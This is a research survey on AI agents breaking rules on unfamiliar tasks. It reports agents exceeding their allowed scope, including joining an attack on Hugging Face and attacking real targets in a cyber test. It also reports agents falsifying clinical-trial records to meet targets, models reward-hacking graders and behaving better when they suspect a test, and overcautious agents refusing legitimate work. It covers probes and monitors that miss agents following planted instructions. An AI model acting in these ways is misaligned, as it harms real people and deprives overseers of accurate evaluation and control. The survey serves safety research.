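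The two problems may be connected. An agent trying to finish a task benefits from concluding that its surroundings are simulated, because the usual prohibitions then seem not to apply. This incentive may partly cause the misreading. Researchers could test this by showing the model the same evidence when nothing depends on its answer and asking whether the network is real. If it answers correctly then but wrongly during the task, better evidence will not be enough to fix the problem.

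According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they recognised that it was outside the scope of their tasks. Many of the agents involved had accidentally received tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately. Since they recognised that the attack was out of scope, this looks more like overriding a known limit than never having learned it.

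### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Developers often train and test refusals in ordinary conversation. AgentHarm, a benchmark that Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks with several steps. Later studies compare responses to the same request in both settings, which shows whether a refusal learned in one transfers to the other.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half harmful and half benign. Each request appeared as a plain chat message, a normal request to an agent with tools, and a request to an agent with added pressure. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it matched one of 20 fixed rules, such as one for filing something without the required approval.

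Gupta and colleagues tested five models, which refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. They then looked only at the requests each model had refused, so a model does not look worse merely because it refuses less in chat. With tools and normal wording, between 10% and 52% of these requests led to an unsafe call.

The background instructions had a large effect, as the table shows for normal requests with tools.

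| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety reminders | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

These models are small or fairly old. The tool prompts name specific tools, so their wording also differs from the chat version. Command R's low rates are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

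In this experiment the user asks for the forbidden thing in both settings, so the prohibition is binding in both. The kind of action changes, from writing text to calling a tool. The result is therefore evidence more about whether the prohibition extends to a different kind of action than about whether it holds under a new incentive.

Several findings suggest that the models had not learned to apply their refusals to tool calls. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools retain substantial information about whether a request is harmful, but refuse at a different threshold. A failure to detect harm therefore doesn't explain the change. Much of the change also appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone had told the model to use it, so that part can't be explained by a new goal outweighing the rule.

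*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that when open-weight models made a tool call for a harmful request, 33.6% of the calls were followed by a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A model that had weighed the rule against the task and decided to proceed would have little reason to refuse as well. It seems more likely that training had taught the models to refuse in their written answers but not to withhold the tool call.

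Gupta and colleagues looked for the same effect inside the models. They compared the average internal activity for harmful and benign chat requests and used the difference as a signal associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were present. A randomly chosen unsafe call also had a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one 76% to 86% of the time. But restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, so the weaker signal is only part of the explanation.

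A model can also fail to refuse because accumulated tool results make the harmful intent of the original request less prominent. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) gives this as a partial explanation for weaker refusals in models that handle images as well as text. Repeating the original request and image before the final answer restored some of the refusals. This result is consistent with the explanation, since the repetition adds no new rule and does not change the incentive.

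### Performance targets that conflict with a rule

Businesses often give agents numerical targets. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. The agent's standing instructions describe its role and rules, and the user's request contains the target.

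In one scenario, an agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database contains 55 patients, but only 30 qualify. The other 25 have a laboratory result of 10.5, above the limit of 10.0. One model decided that these results were probably data entry errors, replaced all 25 with invented values below the limit, and continued.

Li and colleagues call the model's explanation a specious rationalisation because nothing in the records suggested an error, although the explanation sounds like a misreading. A version with a target of 30 could directly test whether the agent misread the records. The agent could meet that target honestly, so the rule against falsifying data would be slack. If the agent still "corrected" the records, it would have misread them. The target of 50 would be the likely reason for the change if the agent left the records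 alone at 30. Li and colleagues made a different comparison, varying how the prompt expressed each target.

Each scenario had one version that ordered the agent to ensure a result and another that only described the result as important. Four language models scored each run, and Li and colleagues counted the run as a violation if the median score indicated an intentional breach. Across the 12 tested models, violation rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The zero rate comes from 80 runs of only 40 scenarios, so the true share of scenarios with a failure could be as high as 8.8% at 95% confidence.

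Orders made only a small difference overall. In the 473 pairs where both versions were complete, agents committed violations in 34% of runs with an order and 29% of runs without one. Mentioning a desirable result was usually enough to produce the violations.

Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs. The models judged 247 of their 298 violations (83%) unethical, with individual models ranging from 61% to 96%. This is good evidence that the models could apply the relevant principles, but weaker evidence that the principles were active during the task, because when judging, the models were asked explicitly about misconduct and had no target to meet. The notes that Lee and colleagues' agents wrote before acting are more informative on this point.

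Two of the scenarios give some evidence that the kind of task matters. In both, an agent checks whether experimental results meet a statistical threshold and then writes a report. Agents preparing a journal submission falsified or manipulated something in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents preparing a grant renewal. The available actions were nearly identical, so a general willingness to break rules to meet a target does not explain the difference. The models may have learned honesty more firmly for grant renewals than for journal submissions. They may also have treated the consequences as more serious for a grant. Each rate comes from at most 24 runs.

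Newer models were safer than older ones in five of nine product families and less safe in the other four. The rate rose most clearly from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between two versions of Grok. Companies have since replaced several of these models, but the comparison still shows that an upgraded model can behave worse on the same tasks. An old test result is therefore weak evidence about a new model.

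### Earlier signs of the problem

An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, traced a similar gap to training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues trained a model on real programming tasks with graders it could trick. The model learned to trick them and also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

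The researchers then gave the model safety training with ordinary chat prompts. It behaved well on evaluations that resembled chat, but the misconduct persisted on agentic tasks. This is unusually direct evidence that a model can fail to learn a rule for a particular kind of task, because the researchers knew the safety training had covered only conversations. In most other studies, researchers have to guess what the training examples contained.

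Researchers already called a related failure "goal misgeneralization". In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to run to the right, which during training had always earned the same reward as fetching the coin.

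Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea to language models in the same year. One model learned from examples to ask for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. Given an expression with no unknowns, it still asked an unnecessary question. The examples fit both "ask when something is missing" and "always ask first", just as task A fits both "X is forbidden" and "X is useless".

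Goal misgeneralization can occur even when there is no rule or the model doesn't understand one. The office agent that writes down an approval requirement and then overrides it has a different problem from the agent that ran past the coin. More examples in which the two goals conflict should help the agent that ran past the coin. They may also help the office agent, but by making it give more weight to a rule it already knows.

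### Training on the tasks where rules matter

If a model has not learned to apply a rule to a kind of task, the obvious remedy is to train it on that kind of task. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more varied safety training reduced the misconduct that remained after chat training. In the video game, placing the coin at random in even a small share of training levels helped the agent pursue the coin.

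How closely the training has to match the new task is less clear. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested whether training on text alone could be enough. It trained models without any tool calls, on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal answers. It then tested them on 296 different harmful behaviours with a tool available.

Three combinations of model and training method made fewer harmful calls without losing the harmless behaviour tested. So what the models learned from text sometimes carried over to an action that never appeared in training. But this was a small pilot with one training run per combination, and the method did not work as cleanly on every model. The tests also used new examples of harmful requests, so they don't show whether a model would respect an approval rule when a legitimate job rewarded breaking it.

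To test whether learned prohibitions hold on new tasks, a designer should keep whole kinds of rules and incentives out of training. For example, training could use payment approvals and deadlines, while the test uses legal holds and sales targets. If the test only changes the names and amounts in the training tasks, an agent could do well by recognising the template.

Stating the rule in the user's instructions requires no training. In the office experiment, agents broke rules stated this way far less often than rules in documents. Safety reminders also reduced unsafe calls in all five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, though by very different amounts. But someone has to know which rule the task will reward breaking, and put it in the prompt. A toaster owner who does not think to mention plates when training a robot may not think to mention them in a prompt either.

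### Training models to reason over written rules

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced another approach in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to work out how they apply before it answers. The training has two main stages:

1. Give a model the written rules, collect examples in which it reasons over them and answers well, and train the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt. The model then has to recall the rules by itself.
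2. Use reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply. The model that scores the answers can see the written rules.

Training on the rule itself, and not only on behaviour consistent with it, could help with the coverage problem because a written rule can apply to tasks that no example contains. Someone still has to write the rule, so the method does not reveal prohibitions that nobody has thought of.

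*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), measured how well training against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, transfers to new tasks. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, on principles against such actions, then tested them on 26 evaluations that differed from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

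These effects are large, and because the tasks were unfamiliar, they are stronger evidence of transfer than results on new examples from a training template would be. However, the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may account for part of the improvement. Rare serious failures also remained.

The office experiments suggest a limit to this approach. Many of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested were shown the rule, wrote it down and still broke it. Reasoning over a rule helps most when the model would otherwise fail to recall it or see that it applies. If the model sees the rule and breaks it anyway, training also has to reward it for stopping with the job unfinished. Li and colleagues recommend such training, with examples in which rules and targets conflict and the model has to put the rules first. They also want models to treat rules as limits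 on the available plans, as a constrained Markov decision process does, rather than as penalties to trade against success.

### Explaining the reasons for rules

Apart from a few hard constraints, Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on explanations than on lists of rules. One reason it gives is that a narrow rule may teach a model something broader than intended. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic. A model that had to follow this rule even when it did the person no good might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping.

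Giving a model the reason for a rule can also help it decide what to do when the details change. Suppose a company requires two signatures because an employee once stole money while acting alone. An agent given this reason has grounds to distrust a new emergency payment option, even if the rule never mentions it. With only the rule to go on, an agent might find that the rule covers the normal payment form and use the emergency option instead. In the sampled runs that Lee and colleagues examined, an exception option was the most common route to a breach, accounting for 52 of 178 cases.

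Giving an agent reasons for a rule also has a drawback, because the agent can argue with them. If it is sure no theft is taking place, it might conclude that the second signature has no purpose today. A firm rule leaves less room for this kind of argument, so there is a good case for keeping firm rules where mistakes would be very serious.

Some experiments support including explanations in training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on responses that explained the reasons for acting well improved behaviour in staged dilemmas more than training on examples of good behaviour alone. The reward hacking study by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports this indirectly. When they told the model during training that tricking the grader was acceptable in that setting, it still learned the tricks, but far less of the wider misconduct followed. The model did much the same thing in training with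 or without this statement, so what it learned depended on how the prompt explained the behaviour.

Neither study settles whether knowing the reason for a rule would keep an agent obeying it on new tasks that reward breaking it, when no training task did. A clean test would train two copies of a model on the same legitimate office jobs, in which breaking the rule gains nothing. One copy would be given only the rule and the other the rule and the reason for it, with the two texts matched in length. Both would then be tested on jobs that reward breaking the rule in a way that never came up in training. The test would also need jobs where the rule does not apply, to check that the explanation had not simply made the model more cautious.

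### Refusing too much

An agent can also refuse to do things it should do, the language-model version of an over-conservative constraint. This can inflate its safety score. In tests by Lee and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b often used no work tool and had the lowest rate of acting when no rule prohibited the action, so some of its apparent obedience was a failure to do the task.

The version without a rule is therefore important to their benchmark, because an agent that has learned to avoid everything resembling a breach will fail it. Benchmarks in which stopping is always correct cannot detect such overcaution.

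Several remedies also reduced legitimate tool use. After the text-only refusal training in *Before Retrieval Begins*, the small model Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but its rate of calling the tool for benign requests fell to 80.7%. Gupta and colleagues could nearly eliminate unsafe calls by strengthening the internal refusal signal, but only at levels that also suppressed legitimate tool use or damaged the quality of the output. Even when they only restored the signal to its level in chat, the model replaced most of the prevented calls with no call at all and few with safer ones. By contrast, Guan and colleagues reported that deliberative alignment reduced unnecessary refusals while improving resistance to misuse.

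Developers also add separate classifiers that block requests regardless of what the model would do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model's cybersecurity abilities had increased, and accepted that the classifiers would block some benign uses. In early testing of the next version, Fable 5.2, Pogorelec reports about 55% fewer blocks overall, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as strong as before. If so, most of the difference comes from requests that the older classifiers didn't need to block. The number of blocks alone can't show this, because a weaker classifier would also block less.

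How much over-refusal is acceptable depends heavily on how often rules bind. Suppose an agent does 10,000 jobs, and a prohibition binds on 10 of them. If the agent breaks the rule on 30% of those 10 and never refuses a legitimate job, it will commit about 3 breaches. Safety training that cuts the breach rate to 3% but makes the agent refuse 2% of legitimate jobs would prevent about 2.7 breaches and cause about 200 unnecessary refusals, or 74 for each breach prevented. Those refusals are worth accepting if a breach would delete a hospital's records, but not if it would only send a newsletter a day early.

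## Detecting that an agent has entered untested territory

Much of this over-refusal would disappear if an agent became cautious only on jobs where an untested rule might bind. This requires the agent or its owner to recognise such jobs.

A task can be new because it takes the agent into a state unlike any in its training data, as when a robot that has driven only on grass and dirt comes to lava. It can also be new because it creates a new incentive in a familiar state, as when an agent can meet a deadline only by skipping the second signature on a routine payment.

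Most detectors look for unfamiliar states, so they can miss a new incentive to enter a familiar one. Suppose the agent practised task A in a simulator and wandered through patch X several hundred times before settling on the shorter route around it. A detector that counts visits then treats X as well explored. Task C moves only the goal, so the agent crosses X without triggering the detector.

Counting only the expert's visits would catch this case, because the expert never entered X. But it would just as readily flag permitted areas that the expert had no reason to enter. It would also fail if the rule allowed one crossing of X in every ten runs. An expert on task B would use that allowance, so X would appear in the recordings, and the method would not flag an agent that crossed X on every run of task C.

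A detector could measure how much the agent would gain by breaking a rule. This is more useful than comparing the new reward function with the old ones, because a small change in the reward may make a rule bind when a much larger one would not affect any rule.

### Measuring the incentive before deployment

The cost of compliance is exactly this measure. The following test is a construction from its definition, not a published method:

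1. For each rule, calculate the cost of compliance on every test task.
2. Count the tasks on which the cost is above zero. Only these test whether the agent obeys the rule.
3. Record the largest cost at which the agent still obeyed.
4. For a new task, find the best plan that may cross uncertain regions, meaning those that the evidence shows to be neither safe nor forbidden. Then find the best plan that stays out of them.
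5. Calculate how much reward the agent loses by staying out. If this is more than the cost recorded in step 3, flag the task.

Testers who do not know the rule can treat each uncertain region as possibly forbidden in the first three steps too. For example, if the agent stayed out of X in tests on A and B, and X is the only uncertain region, they can treat X as possibly forbidden.

| Task | Best reward with X open | Best reward with X closed | Difference | Result |
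|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 | no reason to enter X |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | largest cost tested |
| C | 7 | 2 | 5 | flagged |

The flag would catch an agent that had learned too small a penalty on B.

If the ground that testers treat as safe really is safe, the difference is never smaller than the true reward lost by complying, because barring the agent from every uncertain region is at least as strict as the true rule. A difference of zero means the agent can avoid every uncertain region without losing reward. The test can still flag a task unnecessarily, because the difference can exceed the true loss. If the 8-step detour on C also crossed uncertain ground, the best cautious plan would be to stay put and earn nothing, and the difference would be 7 although the true loss is 5.

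Both the count in step 2 and the largest cost matter. One passed test on B is weak evidence that the agent will follow the rule on other tasks, even those with a cost of 1. By the rule of three, testers need about 60 independent passes to be 95% confident that the agent breaks the rule on fewer than 5% of such tasks.

The test depends on a good planner. If the planner misses a forbidden shortcut, the test underestimates the difference, and the agent may find the shortcut later. Rewards must also be on the same scale across tasks. Multiplying every reward on task C by ten would raise the difference to 50 without changing which route is best. Language-model agents rarely have a numerical reward, so a rough substitute is to check whether the agent can finish the job within the rules. If a rule prevents it from finishing, and no test has covered that rule under the same kind of pressure, the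 job should be flagged.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method close to this test. The method takes demonstrations and a desired confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to produce a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It then trains a policy under this constraint and checks whether the policy reaches a reward chosen by the user. If the policy falls short, the method reports that there are too few demonstrations. On task C, a constraint that closed X would leave the agent with a reward of 2, so the method would warn a user who had chosen a target of 5 but not one who had chosen 2. Comparing the cautious plan with the open one does not require the user to choose a target.

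### Distance and disagreement during a run

Testers can't examine every task in advance, so an agent also needs warning signals while it works. The simplest is the distance from the current state s to the nearest demonstrated state,

d(s) = min ‖s − s′‖, taken over all demonstrated states s′,

with an alarm when d(s) exceeds a threshold. In a small world, the number of visits to a state does the same job, and the count-based error bound for learned costs shrinks as this number grows. Neither signal depends on the task's reward. Distance also depends on how the designer measures it. A car one metre from a demonstrated path may be on a wide verge or in the oncoming lane, and the distance is the same.

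Another signal is disagreement among possible constraints. If a share p(s) of them forbid a state, a convenient measure is

u(s) = 4p(s)(1 − p(s)),

which is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they are evenly split. After a demonstration of task A, the version space contains a matching constraint that forbids X for every one that allows it, so u(X) is 1. In the five-by-five grid of Chou, Berenson and Ozay, three candidates remained after four demonstrations. Two of the three forbid each disputed cell, so u is 0.89 there.

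Listing the version space is impossible in most realistic problems, so designers often train several neural networks on the same data instead, which can hide the uncertainty. On task A, the usual training loop stops with an empty constraint whatever the network's random starting point. All the networks may then allow X, which makes u(X) 0 even though no demonstration supports their answer. It would be better to compare the most permissive and the strictest constraints that fit the demonstrations. Planning once with X allowed and once with it forbidden makes this comparison for a single patch.

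### Planning with a belief over constraints

A Bayesian learner gives each possible constraint a probability. Liu and colleagues list Bayesian methods among those designed for demonstrations that cover only part of an environment. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, use such a belief to plan. A plan that satisfies every possible constraint is often infeasible, they argue, because in a cluttered home the demonstrations would have to bring the robot up against every obstacle. Their method has four steps:

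1. Describe the forbidden region as a set of boxes with unknown positions and sizes θ, and find every θ for which the demonstrations satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions.
2. Give every θ that fails the conditions a probability of zero, and rescale the others so that they add up to 1.
3. Find the cheapest plan for which P(plan is safe) ≥ 1 − ε, where ε is the risk the user accepts. If no ε is given, find the safest plan available.
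4. Carry out the plan, update the belief with anything the robot's sensors detect, and plan again if necessary.

One of their experiments includes a slack constraint. A simulated quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight, which they represented as an unknown limit on the squared size of the control input. This quantity peaked at 97.85 in the only demonstration, and the optimality conditions showed that the limit had not affected the flight. The learner therefore treated values up to 97.85 as safe and values between 97.85 and 100 as possibly unsafe. If every limit in that range is equally likely, a plan that peaks at 98 has a 93% chance of being safe, and one that peaks at 99 has a 47% chance.

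On the new task, the quadrotor started lower and had too little time for any plan that satisfied all the possible constraints. The planner generated a path over every possible version of the obstacle, which risked exceeding the control limit, and alternatives in case the limit turned out to be too low. It averaged 0.54 violations per run, compared with 1.30 for a planner that enforced a random sample of possible constraints and 9.10 for one that avoided only the regions known to be unsafe.

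The method also achieved a lower cost in a maze with uncertain obstacles. Its planner, which weighed the risks, had an average cost of 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that stayed on ground guaranteed to be safe.

These results are favourable partly because Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints uniformly from the set the learner considered possible, so its starting probabilities were right. In practice the starting probabilities may be wrong, and demonstrations of a slack constraint do not correct them. If the designer starts with a 10% probability that X is forbidden, demonstrations of task A leave it at 10%. On task C, a planner that must be 90% sure that a path is safe then crosses X, and one that must be 95% sure goes around it.

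The belief can also reveal that the designer's description of the constraint is wrong. In one simulation, a robot arm was initially planning under the assumption that a single box-shaped region was forbidden. It then bumped into a second object. No single box was consistent with both the contact and the demonstrations, so the version space was empty, and the method added another box and planned again. This alarm is useful, but it came only after a collision, which would be unacceptable if the object were a person.

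Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues instead represent belief about each route as a beta distribution, produced by a neural network, over the share of people who would judge the route safe. Their method scores the route by a low quantile of this distribution rather than its average. At 90% confidence, a route with no evidence either way scores 0.10, and one with the equivalent of nine safe examples and no unsafe ones scores 0.79. The method's weakness is that the network determines how much each demonstration counts as evidence about a new route. More recordings of task A should not raise X's score, but they could if the network treats X as similar to the ground around it.

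### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to a reward that someone has written down. A designer usually chooses a reward by checking that it works in the situations she has in mind. The agent should therefore treat the reward as evidence about what she wants there, and remain uncertain about other situations. If w is a possible set of true reward weights and w̃ the set she wrote, the probability of w is

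P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average amount of each feature, such as steps on grass, that an agent following w̃ collects in training. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the corresponding exponentials for all the rewards she might have written.

In the paper's main example, the training map contains only dirt, grass and a target. The amount of lava in φ̃ is zero, so the weight on lava drops out of the formula, just as the penalty for X dropped out on task A. A reward with a huge penalty for lava remains as likely as before training. The agent then chooses the route with the best worst-case score across the plausible rewards, so it avoids the lava.

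Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested unfamiliar states, namely new terrain and new combinations of sensor readings. The same reasoning could work for a new incentive. Suppose a designer sets a penalty of 2 for entering X and checks the agent on task B. Much larger penalties would have passed the same check, so an agent that plans for the worst case goes around X on task C.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because a reward is only good or bad compared with something. If the agent compares every plan with staying where it is, it will stay put when the rewards are too uncertain. If it compares plans with its average experience in training, it will try to repeat that experience. Comparing with training experience worked best in the lava tests, probably because the new maps usually contained a route similar to those in training.

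The agent's caution has a drawback, since it makes the agent avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Inference was also less reliable when the agent saw the terrain only through a classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. If none of the features distinguishes X from ordinary ground, no choice of weights can penalize the agent for entering it.

### Choosing the threshold for an alarm

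Each of these signals needs a threshold. Conformal calibration is a way to choose one with a known rate of false alarms:

1. Collect scores from m tasks on which the agent behaved safely.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 tasks and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new safe task comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions in the ranking, ignoring ties. Five of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

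The guarantee fails when the tasks change, because the new score is no longer equally likely to take any position. Safe runs of task C may look more unusual than safe runs of A and B and set off far more alarms than intended. The guarantee also doesn't limit missed breaches, since an alarm that never went off would satisfy it.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested how well such thresholds work for language models. The alarms used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text). Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe example scores higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

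| What the alarm had to detect | AUROC | Result with a threshold set for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | caught 64.2% |
| Requests the model would refuse | 0.935 | caught 71.9% |
| Agents about to follow a hidden instruction | 0.922 | caught 0 of 38 cases |
| Unsafe behaviour by a web agent | 0.874 | too few safe examples to set a threshold |

The alarms for high-stakes inputs and refusals used visible text as well as activations. In the test with hidden instructions, an agent read a tool's output containing a planted command, and the probe used the activations at the agent's next step to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The test had slightly fewer unsafe cases than Gao had required in advance, but if the cases were independent, the true detection rate is unlikely to be above about 8%.

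An alarm can rank most unsafe examples above most safe ones and still miss every unsafe example at a strict threshold. This happens when the few safe examples that determine the threshold score higher than all the unsafe ones, which barely lowers the AUROC. The agent attempted each case ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case. A false-alarm rate of 5% per attempt would become about 40% over ten independent attempts, so designers should set the threshold for whole tasks rather than for single steps.

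The false-alarm rates did not transfer reliably either. When Gao set thresholds for 10% false alarms, the actual rates on the hidden-instruction test were 18.7% with activations alone and 20.0% with visible text added. Gao requires 95% confidence in the chosen threshold, which takes at least 29 safe examples for a 10% rate and 59 for a 5% rate, but only 23 independent safe examples were available for the web agent.

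### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Probes can also stop working when they have to detect a different kind of behaviour. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes for deception. Three of them separated honest from deceptive answers perfectly on examples like those in their training data. On two other sets of examples combined, the best AUROC was 0.722.

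Most of that drop came from the role-play set, one of the two new sets. In the training data, the instructions determined whether an answer was deceptive, and the answers were identical. The other new set was similar, and four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on it. In the role-play set, the deception was in the content of the answer, and the best score was 0.706. A comparable probe on a larger model reached 0.964 on the role-play set, so model size may matter.

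Detectors of hallucination, in which a model states something false or unsupported, show a similar weakness. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), both simple probes and more complex methods performed close to chance outside their training distribution, even when the new question-answering task had a similar structure to the one they were trained on.

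A probe trained on skipped payment approvals may therefore fail on legal holds. None of these studies tried to detect a new incentive directly. Researchers could train a probe to distinguish jobs an agent can finish within the rules from jobs it can't, then test the probe on a rule absent from its training. If this worked, it would extend the compliance-cost test to agents without a numerical reward.

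Another option is to ask the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives some evidence on this from an incident during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

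Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This suggests that the model's stated judgment can be right when its behaviour is wrong. Asking the model directly about any action with outside effects before it acts might therefore catch some breaches, provided that software blocks the action when the answer is unfavourable. Reading the reasoning the model produces as it works would not be enough, because that reasoning often gave invalid grounds for believing that the targets were simulated.

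UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. An alarm that works on one model may need retesting on the next.

### When the agent suspects a test

The compliance-cost test assumes that an agent faces the same incentive in testing as in deployment. This assumption fails if the agent behaves differently because it suspects a test. It may then pass a test with a compliance cost of 5 but break the same rule in deployment.

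Suppose an agent suspects it is being tested in 90% of test tasks and 5% of real ones. It breaks a rule 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 30% of the time otherwise. Testers would measure a breach rate of 3.9%, but the rate in deployment would be 28.6%. More tests of the same kind would make the 3.9% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the deployment rate.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect by adding one line to a task designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Fable 5.2 also behaved well in most of the other environments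 designed to tempt it, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that was not designed as a trap. A low rate in recognisable tests may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary work.

Developers more readily report how often models suspect a test than how much that suspicion matters. As cheema points out, Anthropic's 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, is the share of transcripts in which internal evidence connects the suspicion to a choice. It does not show whether the choice was better or worse than it would have been without the suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluation more often than the company believes.

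Models often do not mention their suspicion that they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this suspicion in the activations of six open-weight models. They averaged the difference in each model's activations across 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then scored new prompts by their position along the resulting direction. At the best layer of each model, the score separated ordinary conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to benchmark prompts contained no sign that it suspected a test.

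The probe's scores also barely predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Testers therefore can't rule out a model's suspicion by reading what it writes. The probe is not a reliable substitute, because its scores may partly reflect differences in style and subject between ordinary conversations and benchmark questions. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

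Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse, as may have happened when Mythos 5 took its targets to be simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting breaches in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment, though testers may be tempted to dismiss them because the model suspected it was in one. In the original incident, the model concluded that real people were simulated.

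A practical precaution is to run the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and record the higher breach rate. If the two rates differ greatly, what the agent gives up by complying on that task should not count as tested.

### What to do after an alarm

An agent that receives an alarm before acting can ask someone, stop, or switch to a plan known to be safe. The best choice depends on the probability p that the action is forbidden, the harm of a breach, and the penalty for asking. On task C, suppose that crossing X does 100 points of harm if it is forbidden, that asking carries a penalty of 1 point, and that the answer is always right. The route around X is known to be safe.

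| Probability that X is forbidden | Go through | Go around | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 2 | 5.95 | 0 |
| 10% | −3 | 2 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 50% | −43 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 90% | −83 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

The entries are expected rewards minus expected harm. Going through is worth 7 − 100p. Asking is worth 6 − 5p, because the agent loses 1 point by asking and then earns 7 if X is allowed and 2 if it is not. Asking is therefore best when p is between about 1.1% and 80%. Below that range the agent should go through, and above it the agent should go around without asking.

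More generally, let G be the gain from the shortcut, L the harm of a breach and q the cost of asking. Asking is best when

q/(L − G) < p < 1 − q/G.

If the harm were 10,000 points, the lower limit would fall to 0.01%. No detector described above can rule out a prohibition with that much confidence. When a breach would be very serious, the agent should therefore ask or take another route whenever the compliance-cost test flags the task.

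Asking takes a person's time, delays the job, and depends on her paying attention. If she wrongly approves 10% of forbidden crossings, asking is worth 6 − 14.5p, and going around becomes the better choice once p exceeds 28%. Wrong approvals are more likely when most alarms are false and she has got used to approving them. But a careful answer also settles the question for later tasks. Someone who never thought to mention plates can easily say whether the robot may break one.

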